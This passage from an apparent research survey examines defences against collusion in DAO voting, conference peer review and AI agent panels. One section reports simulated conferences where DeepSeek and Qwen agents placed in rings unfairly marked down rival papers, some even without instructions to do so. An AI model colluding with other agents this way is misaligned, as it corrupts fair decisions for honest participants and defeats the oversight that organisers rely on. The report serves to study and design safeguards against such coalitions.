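A DAO can add a delay before voting starts, at the end of the vote, or between the result and its execution. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 11 wait between one and seven days before a vote and eight don't wait at all. Waiting gives members time to read the proposal and delegate their coins.

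Extra time at the end of a vote protects against a last-minute rush like the one at Compound. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. On the last day of a Lido vote, members can only vote against the proposal. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated Compound's Proposal 289. The other 44 DAOs have neither rule.

A delay after the vote lets people withdraw their own money, but it protects the treasury only if somebody notices the problem and can cancel the proposal. BonkDAO had no such delay. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) reports that holders at another project, Reserve, defeated a similar proposal within 24 hours of an alert, although Hypernative sells the software that raised the alert.

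Delays also slow honest decisions. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that this can itself be dangerous, depending on what the DAO runs. A lending service, for instance, may have to change its terms quickly when prices fall.

A higher quorum makes a takeover more expensive. BonkDAO's quorum was 1% of all coins. It would have had to be about 5% for an attacker to need as many coins as the treasury held. But average turnout in the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined was about 5%. In a typical DAO, a quorum that high would block many ordinary proposals, and those that passed would usually need the support of the largest holders.

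### Vetoes, and the objection to them

The best evidence for vetoes comes from the ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring coins. In all five that failed, a trusted party could veto the proposal. Among the five that succeeded, Pahari and colleagues mention a veto only at Yuan Finance, where nobody used it. So five of the six attacks on DAOs known to have a veto failed. The pattern is strong, but the sample is very small, and DAOs with a veto may also be better run in other ways.

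The objection to a veto is that it restores the central power a DAO was meant to avoid. At Venus, a veto protected the treasury by overruling a majority of the votes. But veto holders could also use it to block a reform that threatened only them.

A veto is still a narrower power than control of the treasury, because its holders can stop a payment but can't make one. DAOs can limit it further:

- **Elections.** SuperRare's members elect the people who carry out its decisions. Candidates have to prove their identity, so the DAO could take them to court for misconduct.
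- **A veto that only delays.** Feichtinger and colleagues describe a version in which a small group can prolong a vote but not cancel it. They also suggest making each veto expensive, to discourage overuse.
- **An outside court.** At CowSwap and SuperRare, anyone can put down a deposit and assert that a proposal has passed. If somebody challenges this, holders of UMA tokens decide, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

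Referring disputes to an outside court moves the risk of capture to that court. UMA's token holders, who act as one such court, upheld the false "yes" in Polymarket's Ukraine market.

A DAO can also protect a minority without giving anyone a veto, by letting members leave with their share of the treasury. Suppose a bloc with 51% of the coins votes to take a treasury of $10 million. If the other members can leave first with their $4.9 million, the bloc gets only its own $5.1 million share. The large group that left NounsDAO in 2023 left this way. Leaving is usually slow, so it works only against an attack that members can see coming. It also works only for things that can be divided, so it can't protect the rules of a lending service.

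### Choosing reviewers at random

Reviewers who trade favours need to know that they will get one another's papers. *When Reviews Gate Access* shows how far random assignment removes that certainty. Suppose an author has *m* allies among the *A* − 1 other reviewers, and each paper gets *R* reviewers. The expected number of allies who review the paper is

*E* = *Rm*/(*A* − 1)

When reviewers are assigned at random, the chance that a ring member's paper gets at least one ally is at most *E*, the expected number of allies among its reviewers. For a ring of 20 in a pool of 10,000, with four reviewers per paper, *E* is 4 × 19/9,999, or about 0.0076, so the chance is at most 0.76%. Doubling the pool roughly halves this chance.

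Bidding removes this protection. If the conference grants each ally's bid with probability π, the chance of getting at least one ally is at least

1 − (1 − π)^*m*

This formula doesn't include the size of the pool. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, a ring of 20 among 10,000 reviewers got 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion under random assignment. That share rose to 43% when the conference granted 10% of allies' bids, and to 71% when it granted 30%.

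Fully random assignment would send many papers to people who know little about them. The simulation leaves out this problem because its reviewers all work in the same area as the papers. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a compromise. Organisers cap the probability of each pairing of reviewer and paper. A program finds the probabilities that give the best expected match within the cap, then draws a random assignment from those probabilities.

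In a small example, two reviewers, Ada and Ben, each review one of two papers. The table shows how well each reviewer's expertise matches each paper.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The best assignment gives Ada paper 1 and Ben paper 2, for a total of 1.7. The reverse totals 1.1. With a 50% cap, the program has to toss a coin to choose between them, so the average total is 1.4, or 82% of the best total.

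Now suppose Ben has promised the author of paper 1 a good review and exaggerates his interest enough that, without the cap, the program always assigns him the paper. The true total is then 1.1. With the cap, he gets the paper half the time and the true total still averages 1.4. The cap lowers the average total by 0.3 if Ben is honest and raises it by 0.3 if he is not.

A large conference loses less match quality, because the next-best reviewer is often nearly as good. On data from ICLR's 2018 conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, a 50% cap on any reviewer's chance of getting a given paper kept 90.8% of the best possible match quality. In a simulation with the same data, a dishonest reviewer with the eighth-best match for a paper could guarantee getting it by bidding. The cap cut that chance to 50%. Without lowering match quality further, Jecmen and colleagues could also keep close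 associates, in groups of 15, off the same paper.

Capping the chance that a reviewer's bid is granted at 50% is useful against one dishonest reviewer but weak against a ring. If an author has four allies and the conference grants each one's bid half the time, the chance that at least one of them reviews the paper is 94%. To keep that chance below 10%, according to *When Reviews Gate Access*, the conference may grant no more than 2.6% of allies' bids for a ring of five, or 0.55% for a ring of 20. With four reviewers per paper, the conference would have to draw from more than 150 candidates for each paper under the first cap and more than 700 under the second, and few papers have that many experts on their topic.

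Organisers can also change how much one dishonest review counts. In the same simulation, cutting the number of reviewers per paper from four to two raised a five-member ring's success rate from 30% to 46% when the conference granted allies' bids. Dropping each paper's highest and lowest scores removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50 reviewers, but it also discards honest scores.

### Bans on mutual reviewing

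A conference can forbid two authors from reviewing each other's papers. Few honest pairs do this, so the ban does almost no harm, but it also achieves little. In the simulation by Xing and Brian, it cut the chance that a colluder in a simple pair was assigned their partner's paper from 31% to 26%. The ban applies only when both would be assigned each other's papers, and often only one is. That reviewer can still do the favour and have it returned at a later conference. The ban had almost no effect on larger rings, in which the favours need not be mutual.

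Randomised assignment with a cap did much more, cutting the most effective ring's chance from 67% to 31% while keeping 96.8% of the match quality for honest reviewers. It also makes it hard for colluding strangers to tell whether a partner never bid or was just unlucky. Xing and Brian advise conferences to publish the cap, since colluders who don't know about it will keep trusting their partners. This second benefit doesn't apply when the colluders are close friends or two accounts with one owner, because they have no need to check on each other.

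Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, combine randomness with penalties for suspicious pairings. They tested the method on a synthetic conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers.

| | Best match only | Randomness and penalties | Strict rules, no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs who bid on and got each other's papers | 86 | 1 | 0 |
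| Past co-authors reviewing the same paper | 163 | 21 | 0 |
| Match quality | 100% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Computing time | 10 minutes | 18 minutes | Almost 5 hours |

Two methods that used randomness without penalties left at least as many mutual pairs as the ordinary method. The test used loose caps of 90%, so it gives little evidence about strict caps, but it does show that the combination is practical for a very large conference. Jecmen and colleagues acknowledge that none of these rules prevents an author and a reviewer from making a deal after the assignment.

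### When members choose among themselves

Reviewers whose own papers are competing can also gain by marking down a rival. The same problem arises when agents elect a jury from among themselves. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) looked for rules under which nobody's vote affects their own chances of being elected. They assumed that members can approve whichever other members they choose, and care only about winning a place themselves.

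If a selection rule isn't random and never lets people's own votes affect whether they win, it will sometimes reject the only person with any votes. Suppose there is one place, Ada and Ben vote for each other, and nobody else votes. The rule has to leave out at least one of them, say Ben. If Ben then withdraws his vote for Ada, he must still lose, because his own vote can't affect whether he wins, even though he is now the only person with any votes. Alon and colleagues proved that such rules can't avoid this kind of failure unless there is a place for everybody.

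A simple method works if the rule can use chance. The organiser divides the members at random into two groups and fills half of the places from each, counting only votes from the other group. A member's vote can therefore help or hurt candidates in the other group, but not those in their own. On average, the winners have at least a quarter as many votes as the best possible selection. Dividing the members into more groups brings the result close to the best when there are many places. The drawback is that the organiser ignores votes within each group, including votes from people who may know a candidate best.

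Coalitions defeat this approach, because two members in different groups, say Ada and Ben, can vote for each other. Alon and colleagues proved that a rule that resists even pairs can hardly do better than a lottery. Suppose there are *n* members and *k* places. When no one votes, at least two members each have a chance of at most *k*/(*n* − 1) of being selected. If these two vote for each other, the rule can't raise both their chances, because they would then gain by colluding. So one of them, say Ada, still has a chance of at most *k*/(*n* − 1). Her own vote can't affect her chance, so it stays that low even if she withdraws her vote and Ben's vote for her is the only one cast.

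When a lottery picks five of 100 agents, those five have on average 5% as many votes as the top five. No rule that resists manipulation by pairs of agents can guarantee more than 5/99, or 5.05%.

An organiser who knows which agents belong to the same owner can put them all in one group, so that none of their votes can help another of them win.

### Checking who the voters are

Identity checks let an organisation count people or owners instead of accounts. They also allow square-root voting, which fails if one holder can open many accounts. Optimism, a blockchain project, divides power between two houses, one with a vote per coin and the other with a vote per verified citizen. Feichtinger and colleagues list identity checks as a safeguard but don't measure how well the checks work.

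Checking that voters are real and distinct does not stop them from selling their votes. Under one person, one vote, every member has a vote to sell, and those with the smallest holdings have the least to lose by selling.

Identity checks can greatly reduce voters' privacy. Most DAOs identify voters only by account number, and the votes are public. Anyone who obtains a list connecting names to accounts can see how each person voted and how many coins they hold. A service that certifies only that each account belongs to a different person reveals less, but members have to trust it not to issue extra certificates.

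There is not yet agreement even on what to verify about an AI agent. *Toward Web 4.0* suggested three things an agent's identity could be tied to, and each has a drawback. A statement from the operator reveals who owns the agent. Traces of the underlying model reveal less about the owner, but thousands of separate owners may use the same model. A deposit preserves privacy but favours owners who can afford many deposits. Nobody seems to have tested these proposals against a coalition of agents.

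Another option is to admit only people with a track record. ICLR's rules for 2027 count only authors with accepted papers at major conferences as qualified reviewers. This makes a fake reviewer harder to create, but it gives established members power over newcomers. *When Reviews Gate Access* simulated a similar rule in a growing field. Established authors' acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than newcomers' when everyone was honest, and 2.7 points higher when reviewers could collude and mark down rivals.

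### Secret ballots

A secret ballot stops a vote buyer from checking that Ada voted as agreed, but only if Ada can't prove her vote even when she wants to.

Illuvium hides votes only until voting ends, which is a weaker protection because a buyer can wait until then to check them. It does help against copying, since members can't see an early lead and follow it. Feichtinger and colleagues note that such a system is expensive to run on Ethereum, though cheaper on networks built on top of it.

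Secrecy protects voters from vote buyers by hiding how each person voted, but auditors need that same information to detect coalitions. If they see only a total of 60 votes to 40, they can't tell whether the 60 came from one coalition. Fábrega and colleagues used each wallet's past votes to measure blocs in DAOs, and the methods for finding reviewer rings need each reviewer's bids or scores.

| Who can see individual votes | Can a buyer check a vote? | Who can look for blocs? |
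|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as members vote | Yes | Anyone |
| Everyone, after voting ends | Yes, but only then | Anyone |
| An auditor | Only with the auditor's help | The auditor |
| Nobody | No | Nobody |

At conferences, the organisers act as auditors. Authors don't know who reviewed their papers, but the organisers do and can investigate. The drawback is that everyone has to trust the organisers and their software, and a software failure at ICLR leaked reviewers' identities.

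Random assignment makes the conflict somewhat easier to manage. If a conference always chose the best match, publishing its matching data and program would reveal who reviewed each paper. Jecmen and colleagues point out that with a 50% cap, outsiders could recover only the probabilities and could not be sure of any reviewer's identity. Researchers could then study the matching process without exposing the reviewers.

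Secret ballots are harder to arrange when AI agents vote for people. Owners need to check that their agents followed instructions, so they will want a record of each vote. But an owner with a reliable record can also show it to a vote buyer. Members who delegate their votes to a person must also choose between secrecy and accountability, since they can't hold a delegate to account without seeing how the delegate voted.

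### Mixed models and outside juries

Several studies have tested whether different models make different mistakes. Mixing models from different companies helped only a little, and including weaker models added errors. Every agent in these tests was trying to answer correctly. There seems to be no published test of whether a mixed panel resists a deliberate coalition better than a panel that uses a single model.

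Some evidence suggests that changing the model may not be enough. *When Reviews Gate Access* ran simulated conferences with DeepSeek and Qwen models and placed some agents in rings. The table shows how often reviewers took an opportunity to give a rival outside their ring an unfairly low score.

| | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers outside rings | 12–20% | 11–13% |
| Ring members told to seek acceptances for the whole ring | 75–80% | 30–32% |
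| Ring members told to count only their own papers | 39% | 26% |

Ring members from both model families treated outsiders worse even without instructions to help the ring. The size of the effect differed greatly between families, so the choice of model matters, but a panel drawn from both could still contain loyal ring members. Each conference used only one family, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents are equally loyal to partners that run on another model.

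The evidence for using outside jurors is stronger, because DeepMind's independent juries resisted takeover better than juries of peers did. Outside jurors are less likely to have a stake in the case, but they may also know less about it. They need evidence that the accused's opponents can't falsify, such as the shared record in CoordX's simulated town. If outside jurors all run on the same model, they may also all make the same mistake.

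### Answers that a program can check

The vote matters less when a program can check the answer. DeepMind's agents could not make an invalid proof step valid by majority vote, though they still had to catch proofs that assumed their own conclusion. Software can check for that too if a person fixes the exact statement and the permitted assumptions beforehand. That leaves the work of writing the statement correctly, since the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong one.

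DAOs can limit the size of a payment automatically, though they can't automatically check whether it is wise. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest capping the share of the treasury that one proposal can spend. They also describe an "escape hatch", which holds outgoing payments for a period such as 24 hours and reverses any that break a preset limit. A 5% cap would have kept BonkDAO's first loss to about $1 million instead of about $20 million, provided it applied to the combined spending of all proposals in a given period. The same cap would also delay a large payment that members wanted, and Feichtinger and colleagues warn that such limits are hard to get right.
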